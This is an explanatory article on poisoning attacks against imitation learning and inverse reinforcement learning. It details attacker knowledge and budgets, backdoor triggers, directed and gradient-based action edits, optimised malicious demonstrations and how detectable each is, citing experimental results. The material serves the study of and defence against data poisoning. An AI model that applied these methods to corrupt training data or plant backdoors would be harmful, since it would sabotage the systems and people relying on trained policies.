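# Poisoning attacks on learning from demonstrations: attacker knowledge, budgets and detectability

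## How machines learn from demonstrations, and who can alter the data

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robot arms, helicopter flight and game-playing programs, largely because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters, adds or performs some of the demonstrations so that the system trained on them behaves badly, either all the time or only in circumstances the attacker has chosen.

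Most methods use either behavioural cloning, which trains a system to copy the demonstrator's actions, or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what the demonstrator seems to be pursuing and then trains a system to pursue it. A false action in the data harms a cloned policy mainly in the states where it appears and those nearby, whereas in IRL it shifts the inferred goal, which can change behaviour everywhere.

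### States, actions, rewards and returns

Both families describe a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken in it. For example, a robot moves on a grid of three rows and five columns. It starts in the bottom-left cell, its goal is the bottom-right cell, and the three cells between them are a drop. The state is the robot's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Moving into the goal earns a reward of +20, moving into the drop earns −100, and either move ends the episode. Every other move earns −1.

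The return is the sum of the rewards along a route. The shortest safe route (up, four times right, down) takes six moves and has a return of 15, while a more cautious route through the top row takes eight moves and has a return of 13. Alipanah's (2025) master's thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, uses a similar grid called CliffWorld as a test of safety-critical navigation.

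A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the horizon is the number of steps it acts for. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. Robots seldom have direct access to the state, so their demonstrations usually contain observations, such as camera images, instead of states.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats the recorded pairs as an ordinary prediction problem, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. For N pairs of a state s and an action a, training looks for the policy π that minimises the mean negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write as

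L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s).

A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The loss has no term for whether the action was good.

The same corrupted data can cause many falls or none, depending on how the learner turns probabilities into actions. Suppose 100 demonstrations pass through the cell above the first part of the drop, and 70 of them record "right" there while 30 record "down". The loss is lowest when the policy assigns 0.7 to "right" and 0.3 to "down". A policy that samples its actions from those probabilities falls at that cell 30% of the time. If all three cells above the drop have the same mixture, it crosses safely only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A policy that always takes the most probable action crosses safely every time, and starts to fall only once "down" has the majority.

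Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies use action chunking. The policy predicts the next k actions from one observation, then executes some or all of them before taking the next observation. Training still maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions, but an attacker's change to a single action or observation can now affect the loss many times. With k = 20, an action in the middle of a demonstration belongs to 20 overlapping training targets, so one false action enters the loss 20 times. One false observation becomes the input for 20 predicted actions. On Libero, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues also found that the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier,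 probably because people react with a delay.

### Compounding error

When a cloned policy makes a mistake, it changes which states it reaches next. If every demonstrator took the six-move route, the data contain no top-row cells, and a robot that strays there has no recorded action to copy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this problem covariate shift, in which the policy reaches states that the expert rarely or never visited, becomes less accurate, and makes more errors that carry it further away.

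The worst case is easy to compute. Let η be the probability of a wrong action at a state the demonstrators visited, T the horizon, and suppose that after one wrong action every remaining step, including that one, costs one unit. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most η, and it then costs T − t + 1 units. Summing over all the steps gives an expected cost of at most

η × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = η T(T + 1)/2.

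With η = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is about 5 units. If mistakes did not spread, it would be ηT, or 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps roughly quadruples the bound, to about 20.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra loss from cloning can grow with the square of the horizon, T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as T² times the error rate, twice the figure above. The difference matters for poisoning because their error rate is an average over the whole trajectory, so the errors can be concentrated in the early steps. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of error at the first step and none afterwards. That policy loses all 100 steps one time in ten, or 10 steps on average. An attacker who can corrupt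 only a few steps therefore gains most by corrupting early ones, or ones from which the robot cannot recover.

The bound also depends on how easily mistakes can be recovered from. Ross and colleagues show that if a competent demonstrator could take over after any mistake at an extra cost of at most u, and if the learner's error rate is measured on the states it reaches itself, the bound falls to uT times the error rate. In the grid, a needless step up to the top row adds two moves, while a step down into the drop fails the task. To collect data on the states the learner reaches, their algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert what to do in those states, and adds the answers to the data. This also lets a dishonest expert influence every round of training.

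Later theory shows that an imitator's error can grow more slowly than the square of the horizon in some settings and faster in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. If the expert is deterministic and all time steps share one set of parameters, the shortfall in return for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to the horizon. It grows with the square of the horizon if each step has separate parameters, and can do so if the expert acts at random. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some systems with continuous actions, such as motor commands, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the systems damp out disturbances on their own. Chunked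 actions and more complex random policies can avoid this exponential growth.

All of these guarantees assume that the expert produced all of the data. None limits the damage when someone else has written part of the dataset, because the learner may then predict the wrong behaviour with a very low error rate.

### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the demonstrations and a model of the environment to search for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on that reward. IRL is attractive because the inferred goal can carry over to states no demonstrator visited. For example, a robot that has inferred "reach the corner quickly and stay out of the drop" can plan its way back from the top row.

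To keep the search manageable, most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ lists measurable properties of a state and action, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and w holds the unknown weights. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it is expected to take each action in each state. Its feature expectations are the expected totals of each feature along a trajectory, found by multiplying the features by the occupancy measure and summing over all states and actions. Two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same expected return under any weights, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations performs as well as the expert without finding the true weights.

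In any case, demonstrations don't determine the true reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and doubling all rewards leaves the preferences between routes unchanged. In the grid, a penalty of 10 for falling would explain the six-move route as well as a penalty of 100. So would a bonus of 10 for falling, because from every cell, reaching the goal is still worth more than the fall. Perfect demonstrations never enter the drop, so they give little information about how bad it is.

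Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, then adds to each move's reward the end state's number minus the start state's. If the task discounts later rewards, the end state's number is first multiplied by the discount factor. If Φ is 5 in the top row and 0 elsewhere, the reward rises by 5 for moves into the top row and falls by 5 for moves out of it, and the cautious route still totals 13. Someone reading the altered reward table might conclude that the designer valued the top row, although no optimal choice has changed.

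Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that such ambiguity persists even with infinite data. How much remains depends on the model of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator chooses at random but favours better actions, and both the rule for choosing and the environment are known, then the frequencies of the worse choices also provide information about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that shaping is then essentially the only ambiguity left. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, although rewards can also vary freely anywhere that optimal behaviour has no chance of reaching. The added precision is a weakness under attack, because a learner that uses rare mistakes to infer the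 reward also uses mistakes that someone planted.

### Maximum entropy IRL

The method that most of the attack research on IRL builds upon comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrated feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those counts. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

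P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where f(τ) is the total of each feature along trajectory τ, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories. Routes of equal reward are equally likely, and a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. The model can thus absorb an imperfect demonstration as an unlikely event, where older methods that assumed a perfect expert could fail to find any suitable reward.

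Training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The log-likelihood of one trajectory is w·f(τ) − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the feature count the model itself expects. The gradient, averaged over the data, is therefore

demonstrated feature counts − the model's expected feature counts.

In each round, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the horizon to compute action probabilities under the current weights, then forwards from the start to compute how often the model visits each state. It multiplies those visit frequencies by the states' features, compares the feature totals with those in the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights. It stops when the totals match.

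Suppose there are two routes and the model uses one feature, the number of moves. Of 100 demonstrators, 90 take the six-move route and ten take the eight-move route, for an average of 6.2 moves. With a starting weight of −0.5 per move, the model takes the short route with probability 73% and averages 6.54 moves. The gradient is 6.2 − 6.54 = −0.34, so the weight falls until it settles at about −1.10, where the model takes the short route 90% of the time.

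If an attacker replaces 30 of the 100 demonstrations with eight-move trips and leaves the same mixture among the other 70, the average rises to 6.74 moves and the weight settles at −0.27. The learned penalty for each move is then about a quarter of the true penalty. In this toy case the harm is a few wasted moves, but the arithmetic is the same if the feature is the number of steps taken close to the drop. The demonstrations affect the gradient only through their average, so an attacker only needs to shift that average and can compute which demonstrations would shift it most harmfully.

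### Where demonstrations come from

Demonstrations are collected in several ways. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while software records the camera images and commands. Crowdsourcing gathers demonstrations from many people of varying skill. Shared datasets combine recordings from different places for anyone to download. Other demonstrations are by-products of ordinary work. Ziebart and colleagues learned route preferences from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers, which covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. This filter would remove clumsy fakes but not a well-driven trip along a misleading route. If the trips were evenly divided among the drivers, a single dishonest driver would have supplied 4% of the data.

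Different people could tamper with a dataset at each stage of its production. A demonstrator can perform the task in a misleading way. Whoever runs the recording equipment can change what it stores, and Liu and colleagues note that a recorder may contaminate good demonstrations by accident or on purpose. A contributor can upload invented or altered trajectories to a shared collection, and its host, or someone who breaks into the host's systems, can rewrite trajectories already there. Whoever trains a policy for others controls all the later steps.

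Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* that edit access is becoming easier to obtain as large datasets become public, and Alipanah also points to unvetted and open sources. Both infer the opportunity to tamper from the openness of the data. Their experiments poison simulated data that the researchers generated themselves, so the results are evidence of what tampering could do, but not of how often anyone attempts it.

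How exposed a dataset is to poisoning depends on how developers train on it, as well as on its size. Libero has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Five bad demonstrations of one task make up 10% of the training data for that task's policy if the developer trains a separate policy for each task, but less than 0.1% if the developer trains one policy on all of them.

### Describing an attacker

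Two other kinds of attack are closely related to poisoning through demonstrations. The first distorts what a finished policy observes after training and leaves the training data unchanged. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes such attacks separately from backdoors. The second, reward poisoning, falsifies the scores that a reinforcement learner receives during training, whereas demonstrations normally contain no scores. Attacks that poison demonstrations differ in their goal, what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and how much the attacker may change.

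An attacker's least specific goal is general degradation, where any behaviour that earns a low return under the true reward will do. Another is to steer the policy towards a chosen behaviour, such as always preferring one route. A third is to plant a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Alipanah gives the example of a car that drives perfectly until it meets a particular rare road sign. General degradation is the easiest for a developer to notice because the policy performs poorly in ordinary tests, which a backdoored policy can pass.

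An attacker may edit the actions in existing demonstrations, edit the observations, add fabricated demonstrations, or perform new ones, and each method leaves different traces. If an attacker changes only the recorded action at a cell above the drop, from "right" to "down", the next recorded state still shows the robot one cell to the right, and anyone who knows how the robot moves can spot the contradiction. Editing only the observations, as in a clean-label attack, leaves every recorded action as the demonstrator chose it. Fabricated demonstrations can be consistent if the attacker has a good enough model of the environment. Performed demonstrations are automatically consistent because they really happened, but the attacker can use only what a person or robot can physically do under whatever supervision there is.

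Attacker knowledge is the hardest basis on which to compare published attacks. A data-only attacker can change demonstrations but neither sees nor controls the learner. Others also know the dynamics (how actions change the state), the true reward, the learner's outputs, or its internal parameters. At the extreme, the attacker controls the training itself. These types of access can't be ranked on a single scale, since an attacker may know the reward exactly but not know what kind of learner will use the data. The term "white-box" covers several of them. Alipanah's white-box attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true reward weights and the expert's policy or demonstrations, but cannot alter the IRL algorithm. Kalra and colleagues use the same term for access to a policy's parameters, which their attacker lacks. Their attacker edits the dataset without access to the learner, then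 later queries the finished policy for its action probabilities to decide when to show the trigger.

Five quantities describe the budget. The table illustrates the first three with 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p, poisoned share | fraction of demonstrations the attacker altered or supplied | 0.3, or 300 demonstrations |
| q, edited share | fraction of steps changed within one altered demonstration | 0.3, or 30 steps out of 100 |
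| c, sample share | fraction of all state-action pairs that are corrupt | 9,000 of 100,000, or 9% |
| ε, similarity bound | largest distance allowed between the attacker's and the expert's feature expectations | 0.5 moves per trip in the two-route task |
| B, trigger budget | number of time steps at which the attacker may show a trigger to the deployed policy | 5 steps |

When demonstrations have equal length, c is p times q, and 0.3 × 0.3 gives the 9% in the table. If the altered demonstrations were twice as long as the rest, the same p and q would give almost 14%. Nor does c alone determine p and q. A sample share of 9% could mean 90 wholly false demonstrations, which a developer might discard, or nine false steps in each of the 1,000, which would leave no demonstration clean. Liu and colleagues define corruption by c and allow it to be anything below one half. They also let the adversary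 choose which pairs to change, so their tolerance figures do not translate directly into a number of dishonest contributors.

Researchers also calculate the poisoned share from different totals. When Kalra and colleagues poison 5% of the frames in which a simulated car accelerates, they alter 2.31% of the whole dataset. Replacing 100 of 1,000 demonstrations makes p 10%, while adding 100 to an untouched 1,000 makes it 9.1%. Symbols also vary between papers, with Liu and colleagues using ε for the sample share and Alipanah using δ for the poisoned share.

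The similarity bound ε limits how unusual the attacker's demonstrations may look. Together with p, it limits how far the attacker can shift the average of the whole dataset. In the two-route task, honest trips average 6.2 moves. With ε = 0.5, the attacker's trips may average at most 6.7 moves, so the attacker can take the long route in only 35% of trips instead of all of them. With p = 0.3, the dataset's average then shifts by only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 moves. The inferred weight per move is about −0.78, compared with −1.10 for clean data and −0.27 when the attacker has no similarity bound. Values of ε from different tasks are not comparable because they depend on how the features are measured. For example, measuring the same trips in metres would change ε but not the robot's behaviour.

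The trigger budget is the only one of the five budgets that an attacker uses after training. Kalra and colleagues set this budget, B, at 100 time steps in their driving experiments. Each of those steps could have more effect on a chunked policy, because a trigger visible when the policy takes an observation can determine a whole block of actions. A trigger that appears in the middle of a block, however, has no effect until the next observation.

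## Changing actions inside recorded demonstrations

The most direct way to corrupt a demonstration is to overwrite some of its recorded actions. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) compares two such attacks on behavioural cloning, one by an attacker who knows nothing about the learner and one by an attacker who knows a great deal about it. Both aim to degrade the learner's performance generally, and neither uses a trigger. Dasgupta designed them to test a method for finding and repairing altered stretches of a trajectory, but the results before repair also show how much damage each attack does.

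### The directed attack

In the directed attack, the attacker has clean trajectories and a model of the dynamics. The attacker picks a start point at the beginning, middle or end of a trajectory and changes a run of consecutive actions from there. At each step, the attacker looks up the state that the demonstrator reached next, then records the action that would have led farthest from it:

a′ₜ = the action a that maximises ‖f(sₜ, a) − sₜ₊₁‖,

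where f is the dynamics model. The attacker doesn't need to know the reward and uses distance as a stand-in for harm. The two can come apart, since a distant state may be harmless.

For example, a robot crosses an open floor from square (0, 0) to square (5, 5) by moving five squares right and then five squares up. Its first move takes it to (1, 0). Moving up or down instead would have put it about 1.4 squares from (1, 0), and moving left would have put it two squares away, so the attacker records "left". On this floor, the farthest action is always the opposite one. With an edited share q of 0.4, an attack on the beginning of the demonstration changes the first four moves from right to left, and a policy cloned from such data moves away from the goal as soon as it starts.

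### The gradient-based attack

The gradient-based attack requires white-box access to the reward function and the learner's policy network. For each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the observation, which measures how strongly the reward responds to a small change in that observation. The attacker then ranks the steps by this gradient and swaps the highest-ranked steps with the lowest-ranked ones. Because poisoning happens before training, in practice the attacker would need an earlier version of the policy or a similar one trained on clean data.

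The table applies both attacks to the same ten steps, with invented gradients.

| Step | Recorded action | After the directed attack | Gradient | After the gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | **left** | 0.2 | **up** |
| 2 | right | **left** | 0.1 | right |
| 3 | right | **left** | 0.3 | right |
| 4 | right | **left** | 0.5 | right |
| 5 | right | right | 0.9 | right |
| 6 | up | up | 0.8 | **right** |
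| 7 | up | up | 0.6 | up |
| 8 | up | up | 0.5 | up |
| 9 | up | up | 0.4 | up |
| 10 | up | up | 0.4 | up |

The gradient-based attacker swaps step 5 with step 2 and step 6 with step 1. Steps 5 and 2 both record "right", so the first swap changes nothing. The second swap puts "up" at step 1 and "right" at step 6. At step 1, "up" is as good a move as "right", because the robot has to go up five squares at some point. Only the action at step 6 is bad, because it would carry the robot past its target column. The attack uses the same budget as the directed attack but produces one harmful record instead of four.

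Real trajectories would also contain wasted swaps, which exchange an action for an identical one. If an expert uses four actions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the gradients are unrelated to the actions, 30% of swaps are wasted.

Dasgupta's text describes swapping observations, while the pseudocode swaps actions. The difference doesn't matter for a policy cloned from single steps. Swapping the actions of steps 1 and 6 pairs the first observation with the sixth action and the sixth observation with the first action. Swapping the observations creates the same two pairs in the opposite order, and the cloning loss doesn't depend on their order. The two versions would have different effects on a policy that predicts chunks of actions, and on any check that follows the trajectory through time.

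### Damage in LunarLander

Dasgupta tested the attacks in LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft uses its engines to land on a pad. A crash deducts 100 points, and a score of 200 conventionally counts as solving the game. Dasgupta started with 1,000 clean trajectories and set the poisoned share p and the edited share q each to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Applying four attack types (directed attacks on the beginning, middle and end, plus the gradient-based attack) at each of the nine combinations of p and q gave 36 poisoned datasets. If the trajectories are equally long, the sample share c ranges from 9% to 81%.

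The attacks had little effect at p = 0.3, but at higher shares median reward fell by 200% to 400%. A fall of more than 100% means the median turned negative. For example, a 200% fall from a score of 200 ends at −200.

These figures don't show how much the attack types differed. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the directed attack on the beginning lowered the median to −227.53. The same attack on the end left it at 144.33, and the gradient-based attack left it at 218.05, which is still a solution by the usual standard. Each attacker had a budget of about 18% of all state-action pairs. Dasgupta reports the gradient-based results twice with different values, so small differences between settings are not reliable, but the highest and lowest of these three medians are 446 points apart.

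One likely explanation is that the attacks concentrate their edits differently. When an attacker changes the first 30% of the steps in 60% of the trajectories, only 18% of the whole dataset is false, but 60% of the records of the opening steps are. A policy that takes its most probable action will then choose the attacker's action in those steps, provided that the false records show the same one. If they were spread evenly over three wrong actions, each would have 20% of the records and the expert's action would still be the most common, at 40%. The directed attack tends to choose the same false action in similar states. Swaps scattered along the trajectory might corrupt only about 18% of the records at any stage, and the false actions would vary.

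The same reasoning would also explain the weak results at p = 0.3. However many steps the attacker changes in each poisoned trajectory, the other 70% of trajectories still show the correct action at every stage. Dasgupta did not test any share between 0.3 and 0.6, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage begins near one half, as this reasoning predicts.

### Where the edits fall

Attacks on the beginning of trajectories did more damage than attacks on the middle or end. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, moving the same number of edits from the end to the beginning lowered the median by a further 372 points. Compounding error is the obvious reason, but LunarLander may exaggerate the effect. Every flight starts at nearly the same point, so early edits to different trajectories affect the same few states. By the middle and end, the flights have had more time to diverge.

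The order could differ in tasks that depend on one late action, such as pushing a plug into a socket. Kalra and colleagues motivate their backdoor attack with the example of a car that accelerates at a red light instead of braking. That takes only one wrong decision, whenever the light appears during the trip.

### The value of extra knowledge

In the setting above, the gradient-based attacker knew far more than the directed attacker but did less damage per edited action. It used the gradient to choose which steps to alter, then replaced the actions at those steps with ones the expert had taken elsewhere in the trajectory. The directed attacker put little care into choosing steps but chose its false actions carefully. Because the two attackers used their knowledge for different purposes, the comparison doesn't show that the gradient-based attacker's extra knowledge is useless.

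*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares informed and uninformed attackers more cleanly. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, but Xu and colleagues also tested plain behavioural cloning on their nine simulated tasks, which include running, kitchen chores and manipulation with a robot hand. They altered a random 30% of the actions, moving each component of an action by at most one standard deviation. The uninformed attacker added random noise within that limit. The informed attacker first used the clean data to train a value function, which estimates the future reward that follows each action, then moved each selected action towards the lowest estimated value.

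Cloned policies averaged 26.6 points under random edits and 6.3 under informed ones. Behavioural cloning ignores rewards, so its average of 38.9 when Xu and colleagues corrupted only the rewards is a clean baseline. Random edits lowered the average by about 12 points and informed edits by about 33, or 2.7 times as much for the same number of edited actions. Part of the difference may come from the size of the edits rather than their direction, because uniform noise moves each component by half the permitted distance on average, while an informed attacker can use the full distance.

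That attacker needed the clean data and its rewards, but no access to the learner. An attacker on imitation learning would have to know or guess the rewards. Knowing them did not help when Xu and colleagues altered states instead of actions. Behavior cloning scored 31.2 under informed edits and 27.2 under random ones, so the random edits did more damage.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of which records are altered from the effect of how they are altered. They altered 1% to 10% of the records of a simulated two-legged walker and trained four offline reinforcement learning algorithms on the altered data. One of them, CQL, scored 3,718 on clean data. With 1% of the records altered, random noise reduced its score to 3,152, while edits in the most harmful direction, applied to randomly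 chosen records, reduced it to 2,129. Applying the same kind of edit to the records where the learner's value estimates were most inconsistent reduced the score to 929, and giving the most inconsistent of those records the largest edits reduced it to 681.

Knowing which records to alter thus helped the attacker even more than knowing how to alter them, the opposite of what Dasgupta's comparison suggests. But the advantage was not dependable, since against another algorithm, IQL, the targeted edits did less damage than edits to random records at three of the seven budgets. The result also does not carry over directly to cloning, because a cloned policy has no value estimates. An offline reinforcement learner builds each value estimate on other estimates, so one false record can distort the values of many earlier steps.

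### Cost and detectability

Dasgupta argues that the directed attack needs a lower budget than the gradient-based attack but is relatively easy to detect. The damage results support the claim about budget, at least at p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, where a directed attack on either the beginning or the end did more harm than swapping the same number of steps. The directed attacker also needs less information and no access to a trained network.

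How easily a developer can detect each attack depends on what they check. In the floor example, the directed attack introduces four consecutive moves to the left, an action the demonstrator never used. Swapping doesn't change the number of moves in each direction. A developer who counts actions or looks for long unusual stretches could catch the directed attack and miss the swaps.

A developer with a model of the dynamics could catch both attacks if the attacker leaves the recorded states alone. At step 1, the discrepancy between where the false action would lead and the recorded next state is two squares for the directed attack and 1.4 squares for the swap. The directed attack necessarily stands out more because it maximises the distance that this check measures. The swap's smaller discrepancy would escape notice only if the robot's movements were noisy or the model inaccurate. A directed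 attacker could instead rewrite the states to follow from the false actions. The edited run would then be consistent, except that the robot would appear to jump wherever the run rejoined the original path. Attacking the end of the run avoids this jump but does less damage.

The comparison also misleadingly favours the gradient-based attack. An attack that leaves the median score at 218 would be hard to notice in tests of the finished policy because it barely changes the policy's performance.

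### How realistic the budgets are

The damaging attacks in LunarLander altered at least 600 of 1,000 demonstrations. A single dishonest contributor would seldom control that much of a shared dataset, and someone who controls the systems that host it has little reason to stop at 60%. The results are better read as a test of whether cloning fails when most of the data are bad than as a forecast of what an outsider could achieve.

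Later studies of action edits without a trigger also use large budgets. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, add random noise to the actions in 20% to 100% of the trajectories from four simulated walking and running tasks. The attacker needs no knowledge of the learner or the dynamics. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical range of the actions, and the attacker clips the results to the permitted limits. If that range is the full distance between the limits, an action midway between them would end up at one limit or the other more than half the time, which would make the corruption conspicuous. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the return from plain cloning fell to about 2,500 when every trajectory was corrupt, while a learner that used a small clean reference set to downweight suspicious trajectories stayed above 10,000.

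Pandian and Baheri report that a policy trained by plain cloning retains about 1 − 0.8p of its clean performance, but also that it loses half its performance at about p = 0.4. These figures disagree, since the formula gives 68% at p = 0.4 and doesn't reach 50% until p = 0.625. Either way, the decline is gradual, unlike the abrupt one in LunarLander. A gradual decline is plausible for random noise because its errors point in different directions and partly cancel, whereas a directed attacker's false actions reinforce one another. Pandian and Baheri found action noise more damaging than corruption of states, transitions or rewards, but their state noise was only 0.05 standard deviations, so the ranking partly reflects how strongly they corrupted each part of the data.

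The budget of Xu and colleagues, 30% of actions, looks smaller, but it requires editing access to nearly the whole dataset because they chose the actions at random from all the trajectories. A demonstration of 100 steps would almost certainly have at least one action changed, so in effect p is close to 1 and q is about 0.3. Some of their datasets were also very small. In one kitchen task with 19 trajectories and 3,680 steps, the attacker changed about 1,100 actions.

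Attacks on offline reinforcement learning have worked with much smaller budgets. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that perturbing 1% of the data by 5% can cut performance by 90%. The attacker trains an agent on the clean data and uses its internal features to group similar state-action pairs. The attacker then looks for sequences of groups that rarely occur, such as turns in a driving dataset of mostly straight roads, and perturbs them until they resemble common ones, so the learner loses its few examples of a skill it needs. An attacker who could see only 1% of the data was 86% as effective as one who could see all of it.

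Part of this efficiency depends on value estimates, which cloning lacks, but a state's rarity should matter for cloning too. If only ten of 1,000 demonstrations include a certain turn, an attacker can control most of the evidence about it by altering six of those ten, or 0.6% of all demonstrations. Dasgupta's attacks chose steps by their position or gradient, not by how rarely the expert visited the state, so the LunarLander results don't show how little data an attacker would need for a rarely visited state.

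An attacker also doesn't have to change the actions to cause general failure. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) proposes deliberately corrupting published demonstrations to prevent unauthorised training. In that paper, faint patterns added only to the camera images cut a robot policy's success rate from 74–85% to at most 7%.

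## Adding demonstrations that mislead reward inference

An attacker can mislead inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) without falsifying any recorded actions. Maximum entropy IRL fits its reward to the average feature counts of the demonstrations, so an attacker can add complete, physically consistent demonstrations that move this average in a harmful direction. Alipanah worked out how to find the most harmful ones, given a limit on how far their average feature counts may lie from the expert's.

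Alipanah's thesis calls the attack white-box because the attacker knows the dynamics, the true reward weights and the expert's behaviour. *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) calls it black-box, presumably because the attacker doesn't need access to the learner's parameters.

### Finding the most harmful demonstrations

The attacker looks for the policy with the lowest return under the true reward whose feature expectations stay within a distance ε of the expert's. Searching over policies directly is awkward, because the chance of reaching a given cell at step 5 depends on the product of the action probabilities at all the earlier steps. Alipanah searches over occupancy measures instead. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step t and takes action a there. The expected return is then a plain weighted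 sum, and the attacker's problem is to

minimise Σ xₜ(s, a) w*·φ(s),

where w* holds the true reward weights, φ(s) holds the features of state s, and the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The solution has to meet three conditions:

- No occupancy is negative, and the occupancies at the first step agree with where the robot starts.
- At every later step, the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the step before. If the robot moves from the cell above the drop into the drop with probability 0.1 at step 3, that 0.1 must appear in the drop at step 4.
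- The attacker's feature expectations, μ_A, lie within ε of the expert's, μ_E, in ordinary straight-line distance.

The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global optimum. On a grid with 28 cells, four actions and ten steps, it has 1,120 unknowns. That number grows with the state space, and Alipanah considers the method infeasible for large or continuous spaces. The formulation resembles an earlier quadratic program for people who distort their demonstrations out of self-interest.

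To turn the occupancies into a policy, the attacker divides each one by the total over all actions at the same state and step. For example, if the probability that the robot is above the drop at step 3 is 0.5, and the probability that it is there and moves down is 0.1, the policy moves down from that cell at step 3 20% of the time. The probabilities depend on the step as well as the cell because a detour worth taking with eight steps left may be pointless with two. The policy can act at random in states the plan never reaches. The attacker then runs this policy to produce as many demonstrations as needed.

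### Why the worst permitted demonstrations do the most damage

The optimisation makes the attacker's own demonstrations as bad as possible, but what the attacker wants is a bad learner. Alipanah proved that the two aims have the same solution if the learner's policy reproduces the average features of its training data. With a poisoned share p, that average is

μ_mix = (1 − p) μ_E + p μ_A.

The return of any policy is w* multiplied by its feature expectations. Multiplying both sides by w* therefore gives

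V(learner) = (1 − p) V(expert) + p V(attacker).

The attacker has no influence on the expert's term, and p is a positive constant, so whatever minimises V(attacker) also minimises V(learner). The attacker doesn't have to simulate the learner. It doesn't have to know p in advance either, because the same policy is optimal whether its demonstrations make up 1% of the dataset or half of it.

Under the theorem, the damage is exactly proportional to the share of malicious data, although Alipanah describes the damage from a small share as disproportionate. If 10% of the data are malicious, the learner loses 10% of the difference between the expert's return and the attacker's. A small share causes a large loss only if the malicious demonstrations are extremely bad.

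The similarity bound limits how bad they can be. Rearranging the equation gives the learner's loss:

V(expert) − V(learner) = p w*·(μ_E − μ_A) ≤ p · ε · ‖w*‖.

The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and the attacker must keep the difference in features within ε.

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and loses 10 for each collision, so w* = (1, −10) and ‖w*‖ = √101 ≈ 10.05. With ε = 1, and if we ignore the limits set by the dynamics, the attacker does the most harm by delivering about 0.1 fewer parcels and having about 0.995 more collisions per trip than the expert. The attacker's return is about 10.05 below the expert's. With p = 0.1, the learner loses at most about 1.0 per trip, equivalent to one extra collision every ten trips.

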